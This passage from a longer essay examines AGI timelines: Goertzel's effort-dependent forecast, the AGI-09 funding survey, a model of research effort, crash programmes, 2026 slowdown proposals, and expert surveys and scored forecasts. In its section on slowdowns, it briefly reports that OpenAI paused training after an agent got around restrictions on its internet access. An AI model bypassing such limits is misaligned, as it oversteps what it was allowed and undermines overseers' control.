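A government that wants to hurry needs some idea of how much sooner AGI would arrive with more funding. Before writing his essay, Goertzel had surveyed AGI researchers on this question. He ran the survey with his father, the sociologist Ted Goertzel, and the risk researcher Seth Baum at AGI-09, an AGI conference held in March 2009.

### What researchers thought $100 billion a year would buy

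The survey in *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) had 21 participants. Eleven were academics, including six PhD students, and all but four of the participants were actively doing AI research. They estimated when AI would pass the Turing test, solve problems as well as a third-grade pupil, do Nobel-quality science, and go beyond human intelligence. They also estimated how these dates would change if AGI research received $100 billion a year.

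The median participant gave a 10% chance that AI would pass the Turing test by 2020, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075, according to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* (2014). A hypothetical $100 billion in extra funding moved these dates by only a few years. Some forms misprinted the sum as $1 billion, which may have made the effect look smaller. But the misprint can't explain the whole result, because participants gave reasons for doubting that massive funding would help.

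Many participants thought that AGI needed theoretical breakthroughs from a few dedicated and capable researchers. Others feared that more money would turn scholars towards administration and profit, or lead the field to suppress dissenting views. One argued that researchers would build AGI with tools developed from earlier ones, and that these tools would take time to mature even in a crash programme. Several recommended modest grants to many groups with different approaches. The full paper, *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011), adds that participants were especially sceptical of funding concentrated on a few approaches.

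Goertzel and colleagues considered these doubts sincere, because AGI researchers would benefit most from more funding. But those with unfashionable ideas also had reason to fear that a large programme would fund their rivals. Attendees of such a conference are also probably unusually optimistic about when human-level AI will arrive, a bias AI Impacts points out, yet they still expected little from more funding.

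The survey weakens Goertzel's premise about society's low spending. If $100 billion a year would bring the Turing test forward from 2040 to, say, 2037, low spending delays it by three years, not twenty. The survey counts less against the effort he proposed. Many participants thought progress required something close to his dozen well-chosen researchers, and several wanted varied grants, which resemble his hundred independent teams. Goertzel can therefore answer that the participants were sceptical about money, which is different from effort.

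### A simple model of effort and speed

Suppose that AGI is 30 years away at the current level of effort, and that multiplying effort by *E* multiplies the speed of research by *E*^λ. If λ is 1, twice as many equally good researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is lower, each addition helps less than the one before, because people duplicate one another's work and spend more time coordinating. Some work may also take a fixed time however many people join in. If that part takes *F* years, the total wait is

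*T* = *F* + (30 − *F*) ÷ *E*^λ.

| λ | Years that nobody can hurry | Wait with ten times the effort | Effort needed to finish in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 years | 3 times |
| 0.5 | 0 | 9.5 years | 9 times |
| 0.2 | 0 | 19 years | 243 times |
| 1 | 5 | 7.5 years | 5 times |
| 0.5 | 5 | 13 years | 25 times |
| 0.2 | 5 | 21 years | 3,125 times |

If λ is 0.5 and no part of the work takes a fixed time, ten times the effort is enough to meet Goertzel's ten-year timeline. If λ is 0.2, meeting it would take more effort than any society is likely to make.

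The AGI-09 answers imply a far lower λ than any in the table. Suppose the world spent $1 billion a year on AGI research in 2009, which is probably an overestimate, and that $100 billion would have cut the median wait of 31 years by five years. Then λ is ln(31/26) ÷ ln(100), or about 0.04. Duplicated work could hardly lower λ that much. The participants' comments suggest they doubted that the money would reach useful research.

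The formula also assumes that effort would otherwise stay constant. If effort is already growing, people would do most of the work late in the period, so a boost saves less time. With λ at 0.5 and effort growing by 20% a year, ten times as much effort throughout shortens a 30-year wait to about 19 years, compared with 9.5 when effort is constant. In the 2020s, investment in AI hardware has grown about 2.5-fold per year. At that rate, a tenfold boost only gives developers what they would have had two and a half years later, so it can't bring the date forward by more than that.

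### Whether ideas get harder to find

Nobody has measured λ for AGI research, but economists have measured a related effect. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues (2020), compared research effort in several fields with the progress it produced. Doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the US economy, research effort had grown 23-fold since the 1930s without speeding up productivity growth, and the progress from a given amount of research had halved about every 13 years.

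These figures describe how the same effort achieves less once researchers have made the easier discoveries. λ describes the effect of more people working on a problem at once. In the formula, the 30 years already include the growing difficulty, and λ determines how much of that time extra effort can save. Economists find the two effects hard to separate because effort and difficulty have usually risen together.

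In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho applied similar methods to software. They estimated how many times a program's efficiency doubles when the total research put into it doubles. The figure for the chess program Stockfish was about 0.8. Estimates for some other fields, including computer vision, were above 1, as Forethought's argument for a software intelligence explosion requires, but the margins of error were wide. All of these programs already worked when the measurements began, so the estimates are of little use for predicting how long people would take to find a design for AGI.

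### Crash programmes

The Manhattan Project shows how fast a crash programme can be. General Leslie Groves took charge in September 1942, and his staff tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945. The project employed about 125,000 people at its peak. It cost about $22 billion in 2008 dollars, according to Deborah Stine's report for the US Congress, *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009).

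Much of the science already existed. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and a British committee had concluded in 1941 that a bomb was feasible and would need only about ten kilograms of uranium-235. Most of the remaining work was industrial. The plants that produced uranium and plutonium accounted for more than 80% of the cost, while Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bombs, accounted for about 4%. Money saved time because people knew what they had to produce. Groves did not know which production method would work best, so he paid for several at once.

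The project also shows that a false belief can increase effort. Many of the scientists joined because they thought Germany was ahead, but the German army had decided in 1942 that a bomb would come too late for the war and had stopped giving it priority. The scientists' fear made them work harder, but it did not affect whether a chain reaction was possible. By late 1944 Allied investigators had found strong evidence that Germany had no bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left, but almost all of his colleagues carried on.

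Apollo also had a firm scientific basis. When President Kennedy set the goal of a Moon landing in May 1961, rockets had already carried people into space, and engineers could calculate how much thrust and fuel they needed. NASA landed astronauts on the Moon eight years later. Stine gives the cost as about $98 billion in 2008 dollars. Nobody can calculate what superintelligence would require in the same way, and people might not even agree on whether they had achieved it.

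Japan's Fifth Generation project is a closer parallel. In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year programme, costing about $400 million, to build parallel computers that reasoned with formal logic. The ministry hoped these machines would hold conversations and translate between languages. In response, the United States and Britain started programmes of their own. The Japanese researchers built working parallel computers, but the machines did not converse or translate as hoped, and ordinary computers became cheaper and faster in the meantime. Goertzel and colleagues report that several participants in their survey cited the project as a well-funded effort that failed while following a single paradigm.

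The three cases suggest that money saves more time once researchers know roughly what to build. They can't establish a rule, especially since people remember Apollo because it succeeded. In 2010 nobody knew roughly what to build for AGI, so Goertzel's proposed effort was more like the Fifth Generation project. By 2026 developers had a method that had kept improving as they used more computing power. That made extra money more useful, although they still did not know whether the method would lead to superintelligence.

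The roboticist Rodney Brooks describes a similar pattern in research generally. He estimates that new ideas take ten to twenty years, and sometimes much longer, to reach solid laboratory demonstrations. Researchers then often rush in and make major refinements about every six months. If he is right, the length of the period that money and effort can't shorten depends on how mature the main ideas are when the money arrives. An approach invented in 2010 would probably have needed more than ten years. Neural networks had a long head start, since the first computational model of a neuron was published in 1943.

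### Whether anyone really tried

Goertzel's ten years, counted from the essay, ended in 2020. AGI had not arrived by then, but society had not made the effort he asked for either. Even that year, the cloud company Lambda estimated that the computing to train GPT-3 would cost a customer less than $5 million.

The version of Goertzel's claim with a dozen researchers is harder to defend. DeepMind's founders set out to build AGI in 2010, and the company had about a thousand employees by 2020. OpenAI's founders adopted the same aim in 2015, and Goertzel led his own AGI project, OpenCog, throughout the decade. None had built AGI by 2020. This is modest evidence against Goertzel, because he had said only that success was plausible, but it suggests that a dozen good researchers were not enough.

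The large effort came in the 2020s. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77% more than the year before, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). They planned to spend in one year roughly four times the combined cost of the Manhattan Project and Apollo, adjusted for inflation. Much of the money pays for data centres that serve customers, so the total overstates the research effort.

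In the 2026 debate *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, Shapira suggested to Goertzel that people had not tried hard enough to meet his date. "The species certainly didn't," Goertzel replied, and added that it was trying now. He said the people who controlled the resources had been unwilling to commit them until ChatGPT impressed them. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so on this account the ten years began in about 2023 and the claim remains open until about 2033.

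This defence is consistent with the original condition, but it is hard to reconcile with the survey. If massive funding would have saved only a few years, a lack of funding can't explain most of the wait. Goertzel has to reject either his colleagues' estimate or part of his own explanation.

The effort also began differently from how he had imagined it in his essay, where he argued that belief would lead to effort and effort to success. Fairly small groups of believers produced an impressive result first, and most of the money came afterwards. Goertzel told Shapira that under modern capitalism people invest heavily in a technology only after it has been shown to work in practice. If so, a speech about what is possible is unlikely to start a huge programme, though it may still encourage the few people who have to begin before there is proof.

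Companies also have reasons to keep spending other than wanting a Singularity. *We Should Slow Down* (2026), a blog post, argues that the two leading companies are driven by competition and by the need to pay off their debts and justify their valuations. A company that is sceptical about superintelligence can still spend more because its rivals do.

Shapira asked how Kurzweil could have known that people would try just hard enough to produce AGI by 2029. Goertzel answered that Kurzweil's data already reflected how readily people adopt new technology. Goertzel still thought people could have made much better chips in 1995 if they had really tried, but he was now relying on a forecast that treats most people's effort as predictable.

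Progress sped up as spending grew. The doubling time of METR's time horizons fell from about seven months to about four, a speed-up of 1.75 times. Spending grew much more over the same years, so the returns may have diminished, as they did for computer chips. This comparison can't give a value for λ, because nobody knows how much harder the remaining problems had become.

Some evidence also suggests that the AGI-09 participants were too pessimistic about dates. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen found that judges in five-minute conversations took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, 15 years before the survey's median date. However, when participants asked about the test, the researchers who ran the survey had encouraged them to think of a one-hour version, because chatbots might find ways to beat a five-minute one.

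### Goertzel's dates and technical bets

Goertzel has also given dates without making them conditional on effort. *This is when experts think we'll develop AI as smart as humans* (Robitzski, 2018) reported that he believed human-level AI was less than ten years away. In a light-hearted round at the same conference, he named 8 December 2026, his sixtieth birthday, and said he would delay AGI until then so he could have a great party. He later told TechRadar he expected human-level AGI in three to five years, around the same time as Kurzweil's prediction of 2029.

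Goertzel gave several dates for AGI in 2026. In a prediction first published in January, he called AGI that year "possible, not probable" and gave 2027–28 as his best guess (Electronic Specifier, *Nine predictions for AI in 2026, from the father of AGI*). In the spring, he wrote in *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network* that it could come in as little as 12 to 18 months but might easily take 36 to 48. In his debate with Shapira, he settled on 2029 but allowed for 2027 or 2032. He expected AI to become significantly superhuman within six to twelve months after reaching AGI.

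These ranges overlap, but two readers who each saw a different one could come away with dates two years apart. The figure of 12 to 18 months appears in an appeal for partners and investors for OpenBGI, his new AGI organisation, where he had a reason to stress urgency. On the other hand, his expected date has moved very little since 2018. The ten years he named then end in 2028, so that forecast has not yet failed, though most of the time has passed.

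His technical forecasts have been less accurate. The large effort of the 2020s went mainly into large neural networks, which his 2010 essay had dismissed. In 2020 he still expected deep neural networks to "run out of steam fairly soon" and thought this would set off the AGI revolution, according to Mind Matters' *Are We on the Cusp of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)?* (2020). GPT-3 came out the same year, and over the next six years such networks produced most of the progress that persuaded investors to take AGI seriously.

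In 2026 Goertzel argued that the networks had finally begun to reach their limits. He wrote that ten times as much training computation now made models only about twice as good on benchmarks. If that ratio is right, capability would still grow exponentially as long as training computation does. METR's time horizons and Epoch AI's index also showed no slowdown over the period he described.

Goertzel has a stronger argument about what language models lack. Developers freeze a model after training it, so it does not keep learning from experience as a brain does. Goertzel told Shapira that the models also have poor long-term memory and little creativity. Companies already work around some of these weaknesses by connecting models to external memory, programs that run code and programs that check proofs. Goertzel cited the 600,000 lines of leaked code in Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code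 as evidence that scale alone does not explain what such products can do.

This partly supports Goertzel's long-standing view that AGI will combine several kinds of software. But in today's products the neural network is the main component and the other software supports it. Goertzel instead wants the language model to supply knowledge to a different central system. His design, Hyperon, combines neural networks with logical reasoning and evolutionary learning. In spring 2026 he described the infrastructure for it as "early but scalable". Nobody knows yet whether AGI will need something like Hyperon, but he was wrong about which technology would attract the effort and drive progress first.

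### Holding effort back

If the arrival date of superintelligence depends on effort, slowing down should delay it, and in 2026 some developers began to do so deliberately. OpenAI paused training on its most capable model, GPT-6 Astra, for just over two weeks before releasing it to a limited set of users, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. It also put its largest planned training run on hold while it added new safeguards. In September it paused other training of its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

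Short pauses have little direct effect on the date. If METR's time horizon doubles every four months, a two-week pause lasts about a ninth of one doubling period. Researchers can also plan their next experiments during the pause.

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier" in July. It asked the US government to help "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Critics suspected the signatories of exaggerating their products' abilities or seeking rules that would protect their companies. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, O'Callahan (2026) replied that he had signed because he agreed with the statement, and that he believed the other signatories he knew were sincere.

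The petition was compatible with progress at least as fast as in 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who signed it, as saying that most signatories he knew wanted a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate". They expected AI to speed up its own development and wanted to limit that acceleration. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was more worried about the existing pace. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes him as saying that he doubted any laboratory could responsibly continue at maximum speed for much longer and hoped voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace.

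In his essay of 12 September, Amodei argued that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to make AI safer. He did not want to halt training. The Indian Express notes that he had not signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause. He explained that the models of that time were too weak to act coherently in the world or to carry out significant deception or cyberattacks.

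The model of effort and speed gives a rough idea of what Amodei's request would take. Suppose critical capabilities are three years away at the current level of effort. To gain one more year, developers would have to work at three-quarters of their current speed, which means cutting effort by 44% if λ is 0.5 and by 76% if λ is 0.2. To gain two years, they would have to cut effort by 64% and 92% respectively. When λ is low, neither a crash programme nor a modest cut in effort changes the speed of research much.

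Goertzel opposes a general slowdown. *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* (Goertzel, 2026) calls Amodei's proposal dubious. In the debate, Shapira asked Goertzel whether he would double the speed of everyone's AI research if he could. He said yes, because his own group would speed up too and he thought it could reach AGI first. He also thinks delay causes deaths. In 2010 he wrote that people who avoid creating beneficial AGI because of speculative concerns are "killing my grandma", since AGI could cure diseases. But he has reservations about acceleration, because he fears a military race between countries. He wants an open, decentralised project to build AGI.

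Others object that a slowdown would be hard to enforce. At a DealBook panel in November 2026, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called for a pause in training the most advanced models. According to *DealBook AGI panel* (Constantin, 2026), the entrepreneur Max Hodak replied that a ban would require "an exhaustive surveillance state".

The amount of surveillance needed to enforce a ban depends on how long the ban lasts. At first, inspectors could focus on a few enormous data centres, which are hard to hide. But if computing keeps getting cheaper and algorithms keep improving at recent rates, the same training would cost far less within a few years, and far more people could afford to do it in secret. Hodak's objection is much stronger against a permanent ban than against the extra year or two that Amodei wants.

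## What surveys and forecasting panels say

Goertzel and his colleagues surveyed 21 people in 2009. Thousands of AI researchers have since answered larger surveys, and forecasting panels now question the same people repeatedly, which shows how their predictions change. Most published dates also depend on an assumption about how much effort people will put into building AI, whether or not the question mentions it.

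### Who gave which date

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It invites people who have recently published in leading venues and combines their answers into one forecast. According to Grace and colleagues, the year by which that forecast gives a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) barely changed between 2016 and 2022, from 2061 to 2060. It fell to 2047 in autumn 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and to 2042 in the newest round, which researchers answered in December 2024 and AI Impacts published in September 2026. Portfolio points out that the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18 in eight years.

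The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. In April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100. Assuming it does, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave the same 80% chance and a median date of 2047. AGI counts as arriving when more than half the panel agrees that it exists, so these dates include any delay before the panel is convinced.

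On the website Metaculus, volunteers forecast events and can revise their answers at any time. In 2020, their median date for the first "general AI system" was 2062, according to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026). By July 2026, Metaculus's own list of questions showed a date of October 2032. To count, the system has to pass a long Turing test and assemble a complicated model car, among other things. The date for a separate question about "weakly general AI", which needs no robotics, was August 2028.

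Heads of AI companies give earlier dates. Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026), citing an October interview. In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House that it expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's target is to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though a company can set a target it has only a modest chance of meeting.

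| Who answered | When | Target | Condition | Date for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, 738 researchers | 2022 | HLMI (every task, better and more cheaply than workers) | Science continues without major disruption | 2060 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2,778 researchers | Autumn 2023 | HLMI | Same | 2047 |
| Same survey | Autumn 2023 | All occupations fully automatable | None stated | 2116 |
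| AI Impacts survey, 1,580 researchers | December 2024 | HLMI | Science continues without major disruption | 2042 |
| Same survey | December 2024 | All occupations fully automatable | None stated | 2098 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | AGI (beats a top-tenth professional at 90% of non-physical tasks in every such occupation, for at most five times the cost) | Arrives before 2100 | 2050 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Same | Same | 2047 |
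| Metaculus, about 1,800 forecasters | July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | None stated | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, about 1,900 forecasters | July 2026 | First "general AI system", including robotics | None stated | October 2032 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 2027 |
| Demis Hassabis | October 2026 | AGI, without a precise test | None stated | 2028 or 2029 |

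Hassabis did not attach a probability to his date, so it may not be a median.

### Why the dates differ

The largest gap in the table, 69 years, is between the answers to two questions in the 2023 survey. AI Impacts randomly assigned different questions to different respondents, with 1,714 answering about HLMI and 774 about occupations, so the wording and order of the questions must explain most of the gap. The gap fell from 104 years in 2022 to 56 in the newest round, but it still exceeds the difference between the sceptical and optimistic forecasters in the rest of the table.

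Forecasts also depend on whether people are asked for years or probabilities. AI Impacts asked half the respondents for the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, and the other half for the chance that it would exist in 10, 20 and 50 years. In 2023, the 50% point was 17 years away for people who named years and 34 years away for people who named probabilities. Grace and colleagues don't know which method is more accurate, so they weight both equally, and their published date of 2047 falls between the two results of roughly 2040 and 2057.

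The analysts then have to turn the answers into one curve. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, describes the judgement required to fit a probability distribution to each person's few answers and to combine the distributions. Suppose three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 90%, 30% and 10%. The mean of their answers is 43%, and the median is 30%. AI Impacts averages its respondents' distributions, while the Forecasting Research Institute reports the median panelist, so a few very confident people have more influence on the AI Impacts forecast.

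LEAP's dates also look earlier than they are, because they leave out the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century. With that included, the median expert gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The chance reaches 50% in about 2057, seven years later than the headline date.

Newer evidence explains only some of the differences. The longest time horizon METR had measured was about 40 minutes when researchers answered the latest AI Impacts survey, and at least 16 hours by the time the results came out. However, LEAP's experts, who answered in spring 2026 with much more evidence of fast progress, still gave a later date for a target that leaves out physical work.

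None of the medians is a date for superintelligence, but they can be used to make a rough estimate. The newest median gives a 50% chance of HLMI by 2042, and AI Impacts' median respondent in 2023 gave a 60% chance of vastly superhuman AI within thirty years of HLMI. Together these imply at least a 30% chance of vastly superhuman AI by 2072 (0.5 × 0.6), since it could also arrive by then if HLMI comes after 2042. The figure is rough because it mixes two rounds of the survey, but it implies a much slower transition than a forecast in which superintelligence follows automated research within about a year.

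### What the forecasts assume about effort

Respondents to the HLMI question are told to assume that science continues undisrupted, which rules out a world war or an economic collapse. The AI Futures Project assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down very much. Its forecast is therefore conditional, like Goertzel's, but the condition is that companies keep up an effort they are already making. The LEAP question includes no such assumption, so a panelist who expects governments to restrict AI should give a later date, even if she agrees with Lifland and colleagues about everything technical.

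AI Impacts also asked researchers directly how much effort matters. The researchers estimated how much less AI progress there would have been over the previous decade with only half as much of a given input. They thought progress would have slowed most if the price of computing had fallen less, and least if researchers had worked less or algorithms had improved less, though they considered every input important. These answers fit the extrapolative view better than Goertzel's, since computing gets cheaper mostly because of work outside AI research. But the estimates varied widely, and so many people answered 0% or 100% that Grace and colleagues suspect some misunderstood the question.

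### How the dates have moved

The AI Futures Project has moved its dates in both directions. When it published *AI 2027* in April 2025, its members considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median dates were later. At the end of 2025, they moved those medians later again. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reports that Kokotajlo then expected the scenario's main events around 2030, and that the group's new model gave 2034 for superintelligence. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the group stressed that it could not confidently predict a specific year.

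By April 2026 the forecast dates were moving earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Part of the change came from new measurements of time horizons, and part from his impression of Claude Opus 4.6, which persuaded him that an Automated Coder would need an 80% horizon of one year instead of three. If horizons double every four months, the lower requirement alone makes the date about six months earlier. In August the group's dates moved slightly earlier again. Then METR published its report on Anthropic, and Mowshowitz records that within a week Lifland's median for a Superhuman AI Researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. Mowshowitz thought some people were now overreacting and others should have changed their minds months before.

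Hassabis's forecast has moved earlier over the past year. In December 2025 he said AGI was five to ten years away, or 2030 to 2035. In May 2026 he said it would arrive around 2030 or perhaps sooner, and in October he said 2028 or 2029. "I'm updating nearer and nearer," he told his interviewer, according to Tom's Guide. The forecast of Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind with him, has changed much less. Legg wrote in 2011 that his distribution for human-level AGI had a mean of 2028, and in October 2023 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he gave it a 50% chance by 2028.

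A forecaster who expects next year's evidence to move her date earlier should move it now. When dates keep moving earlier, as they have on Metaculus and in the AI Impacts surveys, the forecasters may be reacting too slowly. A single large surprise can also cause a run of revisions in the same direction. Sarma and colleagues treat the shift towards earlier dates as a stronger signal because several independent methods show it, but the people using those methods were all watching the same models, including ChatGPT, and may have been responding to the same surprise.

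### Predictions up to 2012

The longer record of AI predictions gives little reason to trust experts. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analysed a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for something like human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the midpoint if someone had given a range. Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030, for example, becomes 2017, 24 years after Vinge made the prediction.

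Experts' predictions commonly differed by fifty years. Of their 62 predictions, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 predictions (39%) by people without relevant expertise. The 15 predictions that had already failed by 2012 were spread over time in much the same way. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts had shown no sign of knowing more about the date than anyone else, although they called the clustering at 16 to 25 years only weak evidence of a bias.

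Armstrong and Sotala also tested a popular theory called the "Maes–Garreau law", which the magazine editor Kevin Kelly named in 2007. It holds that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. For 55 of the predictions, Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy. Only 12 of those dates (22%) fell within five years of the expected death, so the data did not support the theory.

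A date about twenty years away is also convenient because it is close enough to make the work seem important but too far away for anyone to check soon. Several medians in the table still fall in this range. The AI Impacts survey's median for HLMI was 24 years ahead in 2023 and 18 in 2024, and the medians for AGI among LEAP's experts and superforecasters were 24 and 21 years ahead. These medians don't show that individual respondents prefer such dates, because a group whose answers range from "next year" to "never" can have a median in this range too. The AI Futures Project and Hassabis give dates well before this range, so their forecasts can be checked much sooner.

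Armstrong and Sotala had expected experts to do badly. People become good at judging things when they face similar cases many times and quickly learn whether they were right, as chess players do. Nobody has seen human-level AI arrive, and a researcher who predicts it in twenty years gets no feedback for most of her career. Armstrong and Sotala recommended breaking the problem into parts and making interim predictions that people can check.

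### Scores since 2025

Forecasters have made many such interim predictions. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, collected forecasts for 2025 from 421 people, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored them. LEAP has asked its panel about 2026 and later years. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, has compared the panel's forecasts and his own with what happened.

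| Quantity | Forecasters | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems), end of 2025 | AI Digest, median | 40% | 40.7% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks), end of 2025 | AI Digest, median | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), end of 2025 | AI Digest, median | 88% | 80.9% |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming contests), end of 2026 | Todd | 23% | 53% by end of 2025 |
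| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | LEAP experts, median | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | AI Digest, median | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Most of the errors were underestimates. Todd expected more of AI than the typical panelist did, but his forecasts for mathematics and programming were still far too low. He had assumed that progress would slow to a rate between the fast trend that began in 2024 and the slower trend before it. People who extended the fast trend did better. Todd did better on the time horizon, where his forecast of six hours by the end of 2026 still looked possible in October.

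The AI Digest's respondents predicted FrontierMath results very accurately a year in advance. They were mostly junior AI professionals who followed the subject closely, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030. Their largest overestimate was of public concern: they predicted that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, and about 0.6% did.

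LEAP's forecasts of the time horizon are also hard to reconcile with each other. When the survey opened in April 2026, the best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The experts' forecast of 3.4 hours by the end of the year implies a doubling about every seven months, and at that rate the horizon would pass eight hours in autumn 2027. Yet the median expert gave only an even chance that AI would succeed at tasks of eight hours or more by 2030. The median superforecaster gave the same chance by 2028, and the median member of the public by 2037. Either the experts expected progress to slow sharply after 2026, or they answered each question without comparing it with the other.

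The most striking miss was in the AI Impacts survey, where the median respondent in December 2024 expected AI to solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved one of the seven. Todd cautions that mathematicians have not yet validated the proof, which could take years, but AI had also solved other open problems by October. He had estimated a 7% chance that AI would solve such a famous problem by the end of 2027.

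In Todd's judgement, superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it somewhat less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He suggests that what company leaders expected within six months usually took between six and eighteen. The comparison with company leaders is the least reliable, because they choose what to predict and often leave the terms vague, whereas panelists all answer the same precise questions. Todd also argued publicly for an early arrival of AGI, so fast progress makes his own position look better, though he presents the results as his mistake.

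### Whether good scores support early dates

Epoch AI found that AI Digest respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted benchmarks about as well as those who expected it later. Those with later dates did slightly better, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Because the people who predicted benchmarks well disagreed about when HLMI would arrive, their scores are not evidence for a particular date.

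The AI forecaster Ege Erdil expects fast progress on benchmarks but has argued publicly that AGI is decades away, mainly because he thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to how close AI is to doing people's jobs. Lifland thinks they are a better guide, so the same test results lead them to different dates.

The 2025 results should therefore have changed people's views on the arrival date very little. Suppose a reader thought HLMI was equally likely to arrive by 2030 or after 2030. People who expected the earlier date had given the observed results a 60% chance, and people who expected the later date had given them a 50% chance. The results should then raise her probability of HLMI by 2030 from 50% to only 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.5), or about 55%.

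Results from 2026 carry more weight against forecasters who gave late dates because they expected slow progress on the tests themselves. Someone who put HLMI in the 2060s because she thought AI would need thirty years to do research-level mathematics no longer has that reason for her date. But HLMI arrives only when machines can do *every* task better and more cheaply than people, so its date depends on whichever task takes longest. In 2023, AI Impacts respondents expected it to be another 17 years before AI could install the electrical wiring in a new house. Early success in mathematics does not bring that date forward unless the same systems also speed up robotics.

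Revenue is stronger evidence of AI's usefulness than test scores, because customers pay for what they find useful. The AI Digest's respondents were unusually optimistic about AI, yet they expected only about half the actual revenue. But Todd and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment. Both outcomes are possible because a company's revenue can grow fivefold in a year and still be small compared with the world economy.

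Forecasts of superintelligence have not been scored for accuracy. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses, since forecasters learn how far to trust their own probabilities by seeing how often their predictions come true. Predicting next year's benchmarks is a different skill from predicting an event that has never happened, and nobody has yet shown that people who are good at the first are also good at the second.

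### What the sceptics expect to take longer

Some prominent researchers have not moved their dates much. In September 2026, Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, called large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, the French magazine Alliancy reported. He argues that text contains too little of what people and animals learn from living in the physical world. In his view, machines need an internal model to predict the consequences of their actions.

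LeCun has also argued that language models are bound to fail at long tasks because they produce text one piece at a time. If each piece has a probability *e* of introducing a mistake that the model can't repair, the chance of getting through *n* pieces without one is (1 − *e*)^*n*. If *e* is 1 in 10,000, an answer 10,000 pieces long succeeds only 37% of the time. The formula is correct, but the growth of time horizons suggests that models now notice and repair many of their mistakes, which the argument assumes they can't do.

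Andrej Karpathy, who helped found OpenAI and later led Tesla's work on self-driving cars, told Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. He thought AI agents lacked too many abilities, including the ability to keep learning from what they do. He also drew on his experience with self-driving cars, which drove well in demonstrations many years before companies could sell rides in them. He said that going from 90% to 99% reliability takes about as much work as going from 99% to 99.9%, and that a useful product may need several more such steps. This remains a serious objection to dates based on 50% time horizons, because a system's 99% horizon is probably far shorter.

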